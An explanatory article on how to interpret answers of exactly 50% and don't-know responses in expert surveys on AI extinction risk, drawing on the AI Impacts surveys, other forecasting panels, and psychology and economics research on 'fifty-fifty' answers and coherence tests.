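# Fifty-fifty and don't-know answers in expert surveys on AI catastrophe

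## What a fifty or a don't-know can mean

In expert surveys on AI catastrophe, AI researchers and forecasters give probabilities for outcomes such as human extinction. Most respondents write a number between 0 and 100. Some write exactly 50, and others tick "don't know" or leave the box empty. A 50 can be a considered probability or a way of writing "no idea". A don't-know can come from someone who has no view or from someone who keeps their view private. Analysts have to decide how to treat these answers before computing an average, and the average depends on what they decide.

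The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 wave, in which 1,321 researchers gave their probability that advances in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

Suppose five survey respondents each answer 50%. Their answers look identical in the data, but their reasons differ. The first has read the arguments for years and finds the two sides evenly matched. The second would say 45% if pressed, but rounds. The third knows nothing about the matter and sees no reason to favour either of the two possible outcomes, so gives each a half. The fourth thinks any figure from 10% to 90% is defensible and takes the middle. The fifth has no idea and writes 50% as a way of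 saying "I don't know".

### Basic terms

A subjective probability is a number for how strongly a person believes that something is true or will happen. An article in Scientific American illustrates it with a coin. Before the toss, people happily say the chance of heads is "50–50". After the tosser flips the coin, peeks at it and covers it, most people hesitate before giving the same answer. The outcome is fixed by then and they just don't know it, so the number is "your" probability, not "the" probability.

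A 50% probability has two common definitions. The essay *Knightian Uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective* defines it by track record, meaning that half of the events to which a person assigns 50% should happen. Under the other definition, a person whose probability is 50% should be willing to take either side of a bet at even odds. Extinction happens at most once, so nobody can build a track record on it, and bets on it have other problems (see below).

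Fox and Ulkumen (2011) describe epistemic uncertainty as missing knowledge about a fact that is either true or false. They contrast it with aleatory uncertainty, which concerns outcomes that can differ between repetitions of an experiment. Uncertainty about a coin that has landed but is covered is epistemic, while uncertainty about a coin still in the air is aleatory. Researchers who study answers of 50% use "epistemic uncertainty" more narrowly, for the feeling of not knowing what number to give.

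A non-substantive answer does not report a belief about the question: it is a don't-know, a skip, or a number written to express having no idea. Item nonresponse, which means skipping one question while answering others, is rare in the AI Impacts survey. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, on average 96% of the people who saw one of the ordinary questions in 2023 answered it. So if many respondents had no idea, most of them wrote a number anyway.

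### How people arrive at 50

The plainest route is weighing the evidence. Support theory, a model of probability judgement from psychology, puts it as a ratio. If s(A) is the strength of everything that seems to favour A, and s(not-A) the strength of everything against, the judged probability is

p(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(not-A)).

A respondent who sees strong and equal cases for and against an outcome can reasonably answer 50, and for some topics that answer is common. In an experiment in *Epistemic versus Aleatory Judgment Under Uncertainty*, 49% of the judgements about football match-ups were exactly 50, compared with 4% of those about oceans. An answer of 50 is a *deliberate fifty* when the respondent actually holds that probability.

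A *rounded fifty* comes from someone whose belief lies near 50%, for example between 40% and 60%, so the error is small and mostly harmless. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, notes that the economists Dominitz and Manski considered reading every 50 as the interval from 40 to 60, but doubted this reading because the fifties in their data mixed rounded beliefs with expressions of epistemic uncertainty.

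The ratio above also gives one half when there is no evidence on either side. This follows the principle of indifference, which gives each possibility the same probability when a person has no reason to think one more likely than another. Its weakness is that the result depends on how the person divides the possibilities. *Confusion, Indifference, and Compromise*, from the American science-education organisation NCSE, shows this with a card drawn from a full deck. Dividing the possibilities into four suits gives a spade the correct probability of 25%, but careless use of the principle with just "spade" and "not a spade" gives 50%.

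One can count the cards in a deck to see which division into equally likely outcomes is right, but there is no such check for AI catastrophe, and different divisions give different probabilities. Treating "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" as equally likely gives a 50% chance of catastrophe, while treating "catastrophe", "stagnation" and "prosperity" as equally likely gives 33%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to language models and also had them choose among four causes of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures and loss of control. Someone who treated those four and "no catastrophe" as five equal possibilities would arrive at 80%. A respondent who accepts the two-way division and answers 50 does hold that probability, and gives it deliberately, but has a poor basis for it.

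A fifty can also be the average of a wide range. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Geoffrey Irving is a former chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute and has thought about the matter for years. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language news report that relays the British site Express, says that some years ago he had settled on "10 to 90%" and did not feel well enough calibrated to give a narrower range. He later decided that the honest thing to do was to take the mean.

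This answer is more specific than "no idea". A range averages one half only if it is symmetric around one half, and his excludes everything below 10%. Someone who thought the figure could be anywhere from 0.1% to 50% would be just as unsure, but would get a midpoint of about 25% (or about 3% using the odds on a logarithmic scale).

The remaining case is the *no-idea fifty*, an answer of 50% that means "I don't know" rather than a probability. *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2000) describes people who write "50" for the phrase "fifty–fifty chance" without intending the number. People may also choose the midpoint because it looks safe. NCSE cites a Gallup question on evolution where 36% chose the middle of three positions. When researchers added "none of these" and "not at all sure", that fell to 26%.

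### How people arrive at a don't-know

Some people have no belief to report, because they have never considered the question or have considered it so little that they would have to make up a number on the spot. The mathematician Tim Gowers was close to this position when he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he agreed to join partly because "I don't really know how much I ought to be worried about it", and adds that he had thought much less about it than about climate change.

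Others have a belief that is too vague for one number. Gouret describes such a person as holding a set of probability distributions rather than just one. Irving's "10 to 90%" was a belief of this sort until he averaged it. If he had ticked "don't know" instead of averaging, the same belief would have been recorded as a non-substantive answer. Whether someone with a vague belief answers 50, gives another number or gives no number depends partly on temperament and partly on the answer options in the survey.

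A don't-know can also express the view that nobody can know the answer, so any figure is spurious. People who hold this view don't always decline to answer, though. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning: "Nobody knows how to estimate it". In the same interview he called a 10% chance within a decade not unreasonable. AI Impacts answers the stricter version of this view by arguing that policy decisions are bets on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes the guesses down. That is a good reason to ask the question, but it does not oblige a sceptic to have a number. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, reprint an older invitation letter in which they asked leading researchers to respond "even (or especially)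 if you think this exercise is futile or misguided", presumably because they expected such people to stay away.

Finally, some people have a number and will not give it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* mentions weather forecasters who would rather say less about how much they know. It is hard to tell such unwillingness from vagueness or from scepticism about the question. *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) reports that Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, declined to put a probability on extinction and called the estimates "just guessing", but said that the risk is "not zero". Whether or not she had a figure in mind, she rejected zero, and coding her answer as missing would lose that information.

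### Tests that tell them apart

In principle, we can tell these cases apart by asking whether the person also gives 50% to each of three mutually exclusive outcomes, whether their answer changes between a 10-year and a 100-year horizon, and whether they would bet at even odds. The table shows the answers to expect from each kind of respondent. These are deduced from the definitions, not drawn from survey data.

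| Source of the 50 | Three exclusive outcomes | 10 years against 100 years | Even bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighed judgement | Sum to 100 | Usually lower for 10 years | Takes either side |
| Rounded belief (say 44%) | Sum to roughly 100 | Usually lower for 10 years | Prefers to bet against |
| Principle of indifference | Perhaps 33 each | Possibly 50 both times | Takes either side |
| Average of a wide range | Sum to 100, if averaged with care | Usually lower for 10 years | Either side in theory; may refuse both |
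| "Fifty-fifty" for no idea | 50, 50 and 50 | 50 both times | No settled preference |

The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot sum to more than 100%. Someone who gives 50% each to catastrophe, stagnation and prosperity has a total of 150%, so at least one of the three numbers is not a probability. Zimper, an economist, describes the extreme case of an agent who gives every uncertain event a 50% chance, whatever he learns. Gouret uses the same kind of check on stock-market expectations. A respondent who says that $1,000 in a fund will be worth at least $600 in a year is then asked for the chance that it will be worth more than $500. The answer should be close to 100%, so a 50 is a strong sign that the respondent is not drawing on any belief.

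The test detects only incoherence. Someone who applies the principle of indifference might answer 50% when the list has two outcomes and 33% when it has three, and would still pass because each set of answers sums to 100%. If the survey form forces answers to sum to 100%, every respondent passes.

In the AI Impacts survey, respondents answered one of the direct questions on extinction and also had to divide 100% among the possible long-run impacts of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, while the mean on the general extinction question was 16.2%. Since extinction is one way for things to turn out extremely badly, one would expect the second figure to be no higher than the first. A gap like this could arise if some respondents answered 50% on the direct question because they had no idea. It could also arise because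 listing outcomes tends to lower the share each one gets, or because some researchers may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad.

The next hundred years include the next ten, so the probability of a catastrophe can't be lower for the longer period, and for most beliefs about the risk it is much higher. If the risk is the same every year, a 50% chance over a century means about 7% over the first decade, and a 50% chance over a decade means 99.9% over the century. The expert forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) rise with the length of the period, as they should. Assuming rapid progress in AI, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

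But two equal answers can be sincere. Someone who thinks the coming decade will decide the matter should give nearly the same number for both periods. Irving seems to be near this position. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that he gave his 50% without a time horizon, but in Glavred's account he ties the danger mostly to what people do within the next ten years or so. Unequal answers can also come from a respondent with no idea, who sees the two questions side by side, works out that the second number ought to be bigger, and writes 20 and 50.

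AI Impacts' data do not allow the comparison for individual respondents. One version of the extinction question had a 100-year limit, but no respondent saw more than one version.

One test is to offer an even bet. Someone who believes 50% should be content with either side, while someone who rounded up from 44% should prefer to bet against. This is the only one of the three tests that can expose rounding. It cannot distinguish someone who reached 50% by weighing evidence from someone who chose it because they had no reason to favor either outcome, since both sincerely believe 50% and would bet the same way. A refusal to bet is also ambiguous, because many people avoid bets whose odds they find hard to judge, including some who would name a probability if asked.

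A further problem with betting on extinction is that nobody could collect the winnings. The usual solution is for the person who doubts extinction will happen to pay first. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within ten years should be willing to take $100 now and promise to repay up to $200 if humanity is still here at the end, while someone who sees a 5% chance should promise no more than about $105. These figures ignore interest, however. At 7% a year, $100 grows to nearly $200 in ten years, so agreeing to the bet may show only that the person needs the money.

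### Why the problem is sharper for unlikely events

No-idea fifties shift a survey's mean more when the average of the other answers is further from 50. If the substantive answers average m, and a share w of all answers are no-idea fifties, the reported mean is m + w(50 − m), so the fifties barely change it when m is close to 50. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median probability of 50% that the US, UK or EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A few panellists with no idea would hardly have moved the mean. The same is true of the audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an event at Harvard, whose answers to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question averaged 50.5% beforehand.

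Among AI researchers, the median answer to the general question in 2023 was 5%, and Kauk finds that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the latest wave, which AI Impacts fielded in December 2024 and published in September 2026. One answer of 50% contributes as much to the mean as ten answers of 5%.

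The high answers therefore account for much of the mean, and some of them come from people like Irving. Dropping every 50 would remove the no-idea answers, but also some of the most worried people in the sample, who may have thought about the question longer than most. Gouret argues that in survey data generally, taking all the fifties at face value biases the statistics, while deleting them all discards whatever information some of them carry.

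## How surveys on AI catastrophe collect and report these answers

The form of the question determines how a respondent without an opinion can answer. Some surveys ask for a number from 0 to 100, some ask people to divide 100% among several outcomes, and others offer ranges or degrees of agreement. Each form has an answer that can mean "I have no idea," and that answer isn't always 50.

### AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers

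According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions have hardly changed since 2016, but the 2023 wave sampled a wider group of researchers. The first two waves went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of one year's authors at these conferences, and 738 took part. In 2023 it added four more venues and wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offering each $50 for a questionnaire that took a median of about 16 minutes. Of those it reached, 2,778 (15%) responded. Where it checked, the NeurIPS and ICML authors in this larger sample held much the same opinions as the other respondents.

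Each respondent in 2023 saw one of three wordings of the extinction question, chosen at random, and typed a number. All three asked about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but they differed in the cause or the period. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these results:

| Cause or period in the question | Answers, 2023 | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Mean and median, 2022 |
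|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23.0 | 5% | 15.7%, 5% (149 answers) |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 26.0 | 10% | 20.5%, 10% (162 answers) |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 5% | Not asked |

The mean in the second row is 3.2 points higher than in the first, even though extinction through losing control of advanced AI is one form of extinction from AI advances and so can't be more probable. The difference is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. No individual contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both wordings. One explanation is that many of the researchers worked out a figure only when they read the question, and that naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine. This doesn't tell us how many had no view, since people who do have views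 make the same mistake.

The paper reports means, medians and spreads, but not the share of respondents who wrote exactly 50%. The published figures do limit how large that share can be. For the general wording, the lower and upper quartiles are 19 points apart. The lower quartile can't exceed the median of 5%, so the upper quartile is at most 24%, and no more than a quarter of the answers can be 50% or above. According to Kauk, the middle 90% of answers ended at 70%, so about one in twenty were 70% or higher. At most about one in five answers can therefore be exactly 50%, and the true share may be much lower. AI Impacts has published the cleaned responses, so anyone can count the exact fifties.

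Such a count would miss some of the don't-knows because of how AI Impacts cleaned the data. It changed "10%" to 10 and "<20" to 20, and removed other non-numerical answers to numerical questions unless their meaning was clear. Under that rule, "no idea" becomes a missing answer, but a 50 from someone who meant the same thing still counts toward the mean. AI Impacts doesn't report in the paper how many answers it removed this way.

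AI Impacts was stricter about questions on timing. It deleted answers in which a respondent rated a milestone less likely to arrive within 20 years than within 10, and 196 participants gave at least one such answer. It also noticed focal answers to a question about what drives AI progress. Far more people than expected wrote 0% or 100% when asked how much progress would have been lost if an input such as funding had been halved, and AI Impacts suspected that they had misunderstood the question. The paper describes no similar check for 50% answers about extinction.

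Few answers are missing. The three wordings together drew 2,637 answers, from 95% of all respondents, and the remaining 5% includes people who stopped before reaching the question. Even the most-skipped ordinary question, on when AI could fully automate the job of AI researcher, got an answer from 90.3% of those who saw it. More people left at the start, where they could see three pages before the form required an answer. AI Impacts estimates that around 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Researchers who felt unable to answer such questions may well have left then, and the skip rate wouldn't include them.

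SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech press report from 2026, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18% for the extinction question in the December 2024 wave, based on 1,489 answers. About a tenth of the researchers contacted replied. The report doesn't give the share of fifties or skips, or specify which wording the figures belong to. The wording matters because the 2023 median was already 10% for the question about control, compared with 5% for the general one. If the 2024 figures are for the general wording, the median doubled while the mean rose by only about two points. The doubling may exaggerate the change in opinion, because people tend to write round numbers, and when many answers are at 5% and 10%, a small shift can move the median from one to the other.

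### Forecasters and safety leaders

The Forecasting Research Institute also asks for probabilities, but about a more tightly defined event. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) consists of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and members of the public. In the wave of May and June 2026, the institute used "catastrophe" to mean that more than one in ten of the world's people die within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid.

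Each panellist answers for several dates and two scenarios, so a habitual answer of 50% would be easy to spot. Panellists also write rationales, which may show whether they reached 50% by weighing the arguments or by guessing. The institute's summary of the wave reports medians for these questions, but not the number of answers or the share that were exactly 50%.

Some of the 50% figures in the summary were probably set by the question rather than chosen by the experts. The median expert gave a 25% chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI system by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Such regular probabilities suggest that the question supplied them and the panellists supplied the years. In that format, panellists with no idea can't signal that by answering 50%, so they have to make up a year.

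AI Impacts has compared the two formats in its questions on timing. It asked half its respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% probability, and asked the other half for the probability within given numbers of years. For the arrival of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the change in format doubled the time to the 50% point from 17 years to 34, although both groups were supposed to be reporting the same beliefs.

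In February 2026, a much smaller survey questioned leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk before a summit they were due to attend. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. As reported, the outcome is not limited to catastrophes caused by AI. These figures cover only the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers publicly. If the same share of respondents in both surveys answered 50% because they had no idea, those answers would move the mean about half as far here as in the AI Impacts survey, because this survey's mean of 34% is closer to 50% than AI Impacts' 16%. But with only 59 respondents, a single such answer moves the mean by about a quarter of a percentage point, roughly ten times as far as one among AI Impacts' 1,321.

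### Dividing 100% among outcomes

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 549 people, of whom 170 answered. They asked respondents to assume that machines able to do most human jobs would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five long-run results for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The form showed the running total in red until it reached 100%. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a mean of 18% for the worst outcome across all groups, and 8% among the 29 people who replied from a group of the hundred most-cited AI authors.

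AI Impacts has used a very similar question in its own survey. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. From 2022 to 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Everyone who saw the question in 2023 answered it, probably because they couldn't continue without answering.

This format gives respondents no particular reason to answer 50%. A respondent who has no view and treats all five outcomes alike would give each one 20%, so an analyst searching for fifties would miss that person. The typical AI researcher did not split the probabilities evenly. Among academics, the median answers from best outcome to worst were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, a lopsided distribution with little weight on the ends. But a minority who answered 20% for every outcome would barely affect these medians.

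The same default may matter more in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and see one another's reasoning in between. The 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harms included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The $100 billion threshold is much easier to reach than human extinction, so the results are not comparable with AI Impacts' figures.

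The panel gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities the highest mean probability of catastrophic harm, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). An expert with no idea who spread the probability evenly across the five severity levels would put 20% on catastrophe. The two numbers are probably close by coincidence. An even spread has an average severity of 3 out of 5, and the panel's average for this risk was 3.49, so the panel as a whole leaned towards the severe end.

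Without new safety measures, 18 of the 24 risks had a mean probability of catastrophic harm of at least 10%. Experts who spread their probability evenly across the severity levels could have affected this headline result by raising the mean for risks that most experts thought less dangerous. In an invented example, if nine experts in ten averaged 9% for a risk and the tenth's even spread put 20% on catastrophic harm, the mean would be 10.1%. Saeri and colleagues similarly warn that small changes in how their rubric defined the severity levels could move individual risks across the 10% mark.

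Saeri and colleagues also report a case in which respondents gave numbers without meaning them as judgements of the risk. One of the 24 items concerned the welfare of AI systems, but the rubric included no harms to AI systems. The instructions told experts to use the column on human and civil rights and adjust it. Several experts commented that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing, not a view of the risk's importance. Saeri and colleagues left the item out of their main chart. They could recognise the problem only because the experts had explained their ratings in writing.

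### Ranges and agreement scales

Surveys that offer answers in words instead of numbers have a middle option in place of 50%. Surveys were already using words in 1973, when the AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Müller and Bostrom mention. Of those who answered a question about intelligent machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk "negligible" and most of the others "substantial". Michie doesn't report how many left the question blank.

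*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that received 111 responses to 1,090 emails. Most invitees were NeurIPS authors, and about two thirds of the respondents were academic researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

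An answer of 3, the midpoint of the scale, is ambiguous in the same way as an answer of fifty percent. Field reports that 57% agreed that some AIs may have welfare that people should care about, 21% disagreed and 22% were neutral. These figures don't show how many of the neutral respondents had weighed the question and how many had no opinion. An average near the midpoint can also conceal disagreement, even when few respondents are undecided. The mean for "catastrophic risks are overstated" was 3.13, but the academics averaged 3.27 and the safety researchers 1.57.

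Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms, which gives some idea of how much they knew about the subject. A third had at most heard of the AI alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Presumably, nearly all of them still rated the statements about catastrophic risk.

Attendees at the 2026 Harvard event gave their probabilities by choosing one of seven ranges. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* took its question from AI Impacts and added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely without outside interference. The median answer before the event fell in the 40% to 60% range. The respondents were people who had chosen to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rather than a sample of experts, and only 10 of the 89 in the main analysis described their familiarity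 with the topic as expert level. About 180 people attended and 129 completed the first survey. The analysis included only those who could be matched to a second survey after the event.

The organisers labelled the range from 40% to 60% "roughly a coin flip". Somebody with no idea could easily choose it, since it is close to the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty". A person who believes 42% also ticks the same box as a person who believes exactly 50%, and the analysis codes both as 50. The bottom range, "under 5%", groups people who think a catastrophe is impossible with those who think it is unlikely. Many AI researchers gave answers in that region, so we would learn little from these ranges about how their views differ.

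Unlike the larger surveys, the Harvard survey then asked how confident people were in their answer, on a scale that started at "not at all confident (pure guess)". Someone who chose "roughly a coin flip" and then "pure guess" may well have had no idea, while someone who chose the same range and was very confident probably meant a probability near 50%. Before the event, only 17% of the matched participants were very or completely confident. The paper relates changes in confidence to changes in probability, but doesn't report how confident the people in the coin-flip range were before the event.

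### What a low skip rate can tell us

The skip rate in AI Impacts' survey counts only people who left the box empty. Someone with no opinion can also type a number, which then looks like an ordinary answer in the data. The 96% figure therefore doesn't prove that nearly all researchers had an opinion.

Suppose a share u of respondents has no opinion, a share g of those people types a number anyway, and everyone who does have an opinion answers. The share of skipped answers is then

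s = u(1 − g).

The skip rate doesn't show how many respondents have no opinion, because some of them may type an answer anyway. In a hypothetical survey, a 4% skip rate could mean that 4% have no opinion and all of them skip, or that 40% have no opinion and nine in ten of them type an answer. The skip rate is even less informative if some people with opinions also skip because they are short of time or dislike the question.

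Some evidence suggests that g is not small. In the 2023 wave, 621 people, more than a fifth of all respondents, said they had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The example printed beside the lowest option was "I can't remember thinking about this." If people like these usually skipped the extinction question, far more than 5% of the answers would be missing. This doesn't give us a value for u, because people can have an opinion on a subject they have thought little about, but it does show that people who had given the subject little thought seldom declined to give a number.

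The survey's incentives may contribute to these answers. AI Impacts paid respondents and sent several reminders to reduce the bias that arises when only interested people take part. These sensible measures probably worked, but they also bring in people who care less about the subject and may feel that, having accepted $50, they should answer every question.

When a form or a setting makes it easy to avoid giving a number, more people do so. Müller and Bostrom asked for the year in which human-level machines would reach a 10%, 50% and 90% probability, and put a box marked "never" beside each. 28 respondents (16.5%) ticked the box for 90%. "Never" is an opinion rather than a don't-know, but it can't be averaged with years, so Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages. AI Impacts offered no such box, and when people typed "never" it recorded the answer as 100 million years.

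Müller and Bostrom also reprint some results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where participants voted with a wireless device. Three of the questions on the first day drew 123, 89 and 110 votes. People may have been out of the room for some of them, but the question with 89 votes asked when we would understand the basic operations of the human brain well enough to simulate thought, and some of the audience may well have not pressed a button because they didn't know.

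The answer a person with no idea would enter depends on the question format. The table gives the most obvious choice for each format, inferred from the layout of the questions rather than from data on what such people entered.

| Answer format | Survey | Obvious choice for someone with no idea |
|---|---|---|
| Any number from 0 to 100 | AI Impacts, extinction questions | 50, or a figure remembered from elsewhere |
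| Number of years for a fixed probability | AI Impacts, half of the timing questions | A round number of years |
| 100% divided among five outcomes or levels | *Future progress in artificial intelligence*; Saeri and colleagues | 20 for each |
| Seven labelled ranges | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | "Roughly a coin flip" |
| Five degrees of agreement | Field | The neutral midpoint |

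## Evidence on why people answer fifty

Most of the evidence on 50% answers comes from surveys of the general public about health and money. Gouret lists several questions from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey of people over 50, to which between a fifth and a third of respondents answered 50%. In 1998, 32% of respondents gave a 50% chance of double-digit inflation within ten years, and 26% gave the same chance of a major depression. In 2006, 23% gave a 50% chance that shares would rise within a year, and 22% of those asked gave themselves a 50% chance of living to 75.

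A 50% chance that share prices will rise is a reasonable estimate. But a third of older Americans gave the same answer for double-digit inflation, and it is harder to believe that they had thought about the question and judged the odds to be even.

### From "fifty-fifty" to 50

Psychologists noticed the same excess of 50% answers in questions about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and De Bruin, 1999) reports two studies of it. Answers spiked at 50 when people had to come up with a number themselves, but the spike disappeared when they chose from a scale that showed the possible answers.

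Anyone who believes the probability is 50% can mark it on a scale as easily as write it in a box, so the 50% answers that disappeared when the format changed probably didn't reflect that belief. Interviews from the same research support this. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) reports that people who thought aloud while answering commonly used "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty, not to give a number.

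The choice of scale can also remove fifties from people who mean 50%, though. One scale in the 1999 research magnified the range from 0 to 1%, and critics argued that this drew answers towards low numbers, which would reduce the number of fifties whatever people meant by them. In a later randomised comparison, Bruine de Bruin and Carman also found fewer fifties on a plain line from 0 to 100, which doesn't favour low numbers (see below).

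Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, suggest that people who would have written 50 to mean "no idea" mark an arbitrary number when given a scale. Their answers then look more natural but are no better informed.

De Bruin and colleagues studied what makes people more likely to answer 50, using a large sample of adolescents and adults. Fifties were more common in questions about the risk of harm to one person than in questions about the percentage of a population that would be harmed. They were also more common for events that people felt they had little control over. Children, less educated adults and people with weaker number skills answered 50 more often.

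The wording probably matters because a question about a population makes people think about how many would be harmed, while a question about one person, who will either be harmed or not, invites the phrase "fifty-fifty". The effect is hard to explain if every 50 is a sincere estimate. People may think their own risk differs from everyone else's, but that wouldn't explain why so many put it at exactly 50.

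These experiments show that some answers of 50 don't express beliefs, but they don't identify which ones. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 respondents for the probability of living or dying within the next ten years, then asked whether the number was a good estimate or whether they didn't know the chances. Respondents were more likely to say they didn't know when they had answered 50 than when they had given another number.

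People with little education or weak number skills wrote 50 more often in this survey too. Respondents' explanations accounted for the link, because these people were more likely to say that they didn't know, and those who said so were more likely to write 50. This is consistent with fifties often meaning "no idea", although a single survey can't prove causation.

Bruine de Bruin and Carman also checked respondents' estimates of their own chance of dying against facts about them. People who are older, have more diseases or see more specialists should on average give higher probabilities. Probabilities that respondents explained as "don't know" correlated less with these facts than probabilities they called good estimates. The explanations therefore helped identify less informative answers, though the don't-know answers may still contain some information. Estimates of human extinction can't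 be checked this way because there are no comparable facts to check them against.

The "don't know" category in this research combines two different views. In their 2018 survey, Bruine de Bruin and Carman offered respondents four explanations for their answer, following their earlier study. Two described the number as a relatively good estimate that the person either wasn't quite sure of or didn't like to think about. The other two, which make up the "don't know" category, were "I actually have no idea about the chances" and "No one can know the chances". People can reach the last view after careful thought, so counting it as ignorance would be a mistake.

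### Gouret's coherence test

The psychologists either varied the question or looked at how people explained their answers. Gouret instead compares each answer with something the same person said just before.

His data come from telephone interviews with 1,651 Americans between July 1999 and March 2001. Interviewers asked them to imagine investing $1,000 in a share fund and to name the lowest and highest amounts the investment could be worth a year later. They then asked for the percent chance that it would be worth more than a certain amount, and repeated the question for three larger amounts. The four amounts followed a fixed rule based on the midpoint of each person's range.

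Take someone who answers $600 and $1,100. The midpoint is $850, for which the rule gives $500 as the first amount. As noted earlier, this person's answer should be close to 100%. Because people may use "lowest possible" loosely, Gouret allows up to a 10% chance that the fund ends at or below the person's lowest figure. The stated range then implies a probability P between 90% and 100%. If the person's actual answer is Q, the measure of incoherence is

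d = |P − Q|.

Gouret counts answers within 10 points of the implied probability as broadly informative and answers at least 40 points away as uninformative. An answer of 95% is at most 5 points away, so it is broadly informative. An answer of 70% is 20 to 30 points away, which makes it partially informative. An answer of 50% is 40 to 50 points away, so it is uninformative. An answer such as 55%, which is 35 to 45 points away, could be partially informative or uninformative.

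The test works only if the first amount lies outside the person's range. Someone whose range is $700 to $1,300 gets $900 as the first amount. Almost any probability they give for an amount above $900 could be right, depending on how they spread their belief across that range, so Gouret leaves the answer unclassified.

Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, would flag exactly the same answers if he raised his 10% allowance to 20% and lowered the cutoff to 30 points. Either way, an answer is uninformative if it is 50% or less for an amount at or below the person's lowest figure, or 50% or more for an amount at or above their highest. The 10% allowance may look too strict because of earlier research that Gouret describes. Dominitz and Manski asked 200 people for the chance that their household income would fall below what they had just called the lowest possible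 figure, and the median answer was 20%.

A quarter of the people interviewed did not reach the test, mostly because they said "don't know" when asked for the lowest or highest amount. The other 1,231 gave a first probability, and 236 of them said 50%. So many people still answered 50% even though they had an earlier chance to say "don't know". The table shows how Gouret classified the answers.

| Interviews | First answers | Fifties | Uninformative fifties | Uninformative answers of all kinds | Share of these that were fifties |
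|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to November 1999 | 415 | 80 | 56 (70%) | 86 | 65% |
| February to May 2000 | 342 | 66 | 44 (67%) | 71 | 62% |
| September 2000 to March 2001 | 474 | 90 | 50 (56%) | 83 | 60% |

Across the three waves, at least 150 of the 236 answers of fifty were uninformative, or 64%, compared with "at least 65 percent" in Gouret's summary. The true share could be higher because he couldn't classify the other 86.

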